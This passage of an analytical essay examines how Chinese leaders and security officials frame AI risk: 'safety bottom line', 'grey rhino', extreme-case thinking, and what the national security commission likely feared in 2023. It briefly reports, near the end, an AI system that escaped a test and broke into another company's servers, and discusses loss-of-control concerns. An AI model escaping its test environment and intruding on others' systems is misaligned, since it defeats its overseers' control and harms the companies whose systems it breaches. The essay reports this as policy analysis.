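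Xi and Qing Yuan both speak of a safety bottom line (*anquan dixian*), a limit that nobody should cross. The official English version of Xi's speech obscures the term by translating it as "the line of security". The commission's readout refers to bottom-line thinking, a way of planning that starts from the worst outcome. Both ideas depend on deciding what a country must not let happen, but a call to hold a line doesn't tell officials to plan for what they would do if it were crossed.

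Xi called for an emergency response system for AI in both April 2025 and July 2026, but he did not describe the emergency on either occasion. A country needs such a system only if it expects prevention to fail sometimes.

The other worst-case expression that a top leader has used for AI is "grey rhino", the term for an obvious danger that people neglect. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, used it at Davos in January 2025. He had directed the national security commission's office a few years earlier, so he knew its vocabulary well. According to Concordia AI, officials have seldom applied the label to specific risks, and when they applied it to financial risks, they followed it with action. Ding, though, applied it to uncontrolled international competition in AI, and his audience included China's competitors. He compared safety to the brakes on a car,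 without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. Like Xi with his image of a horse that must run both fast and steadily, Ding was arguing for going faster with better precautions.

No leadership text is known to apply "extreme-case thinking" (*jixian siwei*) to AI. Neither Xi's Shanghai speech nor Qing Yuan's essay uses the phrase, though both discuss losing control. One likely reason is that the phrase belongs to domestic instructions for security officials, while those two texts are addressed to an international audience. An unpublished party document might make a more explicit link.

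### Reading the later texts back into 2023

These texts respond to AI systems that did not exist when the commission met. Chen illustrates his second risk with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models from 2026. The "lobster" agent craze and the attacks on water and power systems that Qing Yuan cites also date from that year. In May 2023 OpenAI's most advanced public model was GPT-4, which mostly answered questions. Commission members might already have worried about machines escaping human control, but they couldn't have been thinking of the incidents that later made the subject respectable in *Qiushi*.

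The political reading has the same problem. Chen's fear of cheap, mass-produced propaganda fits a country in which 500 million people use AI, but in May 2023 hardly any Chinese company had been able to offer the public a chatbot. The draft rules of April 2023 suggest that the internet regulator already had this fear, and the commission may have had it too, but Chen's essay alone can't show that the commission did.

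By September 2026, an AI system had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers, the party newspaper had written about the incident, and Xi had asked for measures against loss of control. Chen, the minister of state security, still left loss of control off his list of six risks. His omission offers some evidence that security officials were no more worried about it three years earlier, when AI systems were much weaker and no such incident had occurred. This inference is stronger for Chen's ministry than for the whole commission, whose members include people with quite different jobs.

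A second statement from the commission itself would be the most helpful evidence. It appears to have published no readout since May 2023, and the Politburo's April 2025 readout, Xi's Shanghai speech and the *Qiushi* essay don't mention a later meeting. The commission may still have met since then, as it has met without publicity before. If it keeps publishing a full readout only from its first meeting under a new Central Committee, the next full readout will come after the party congress due in autumn 2027.
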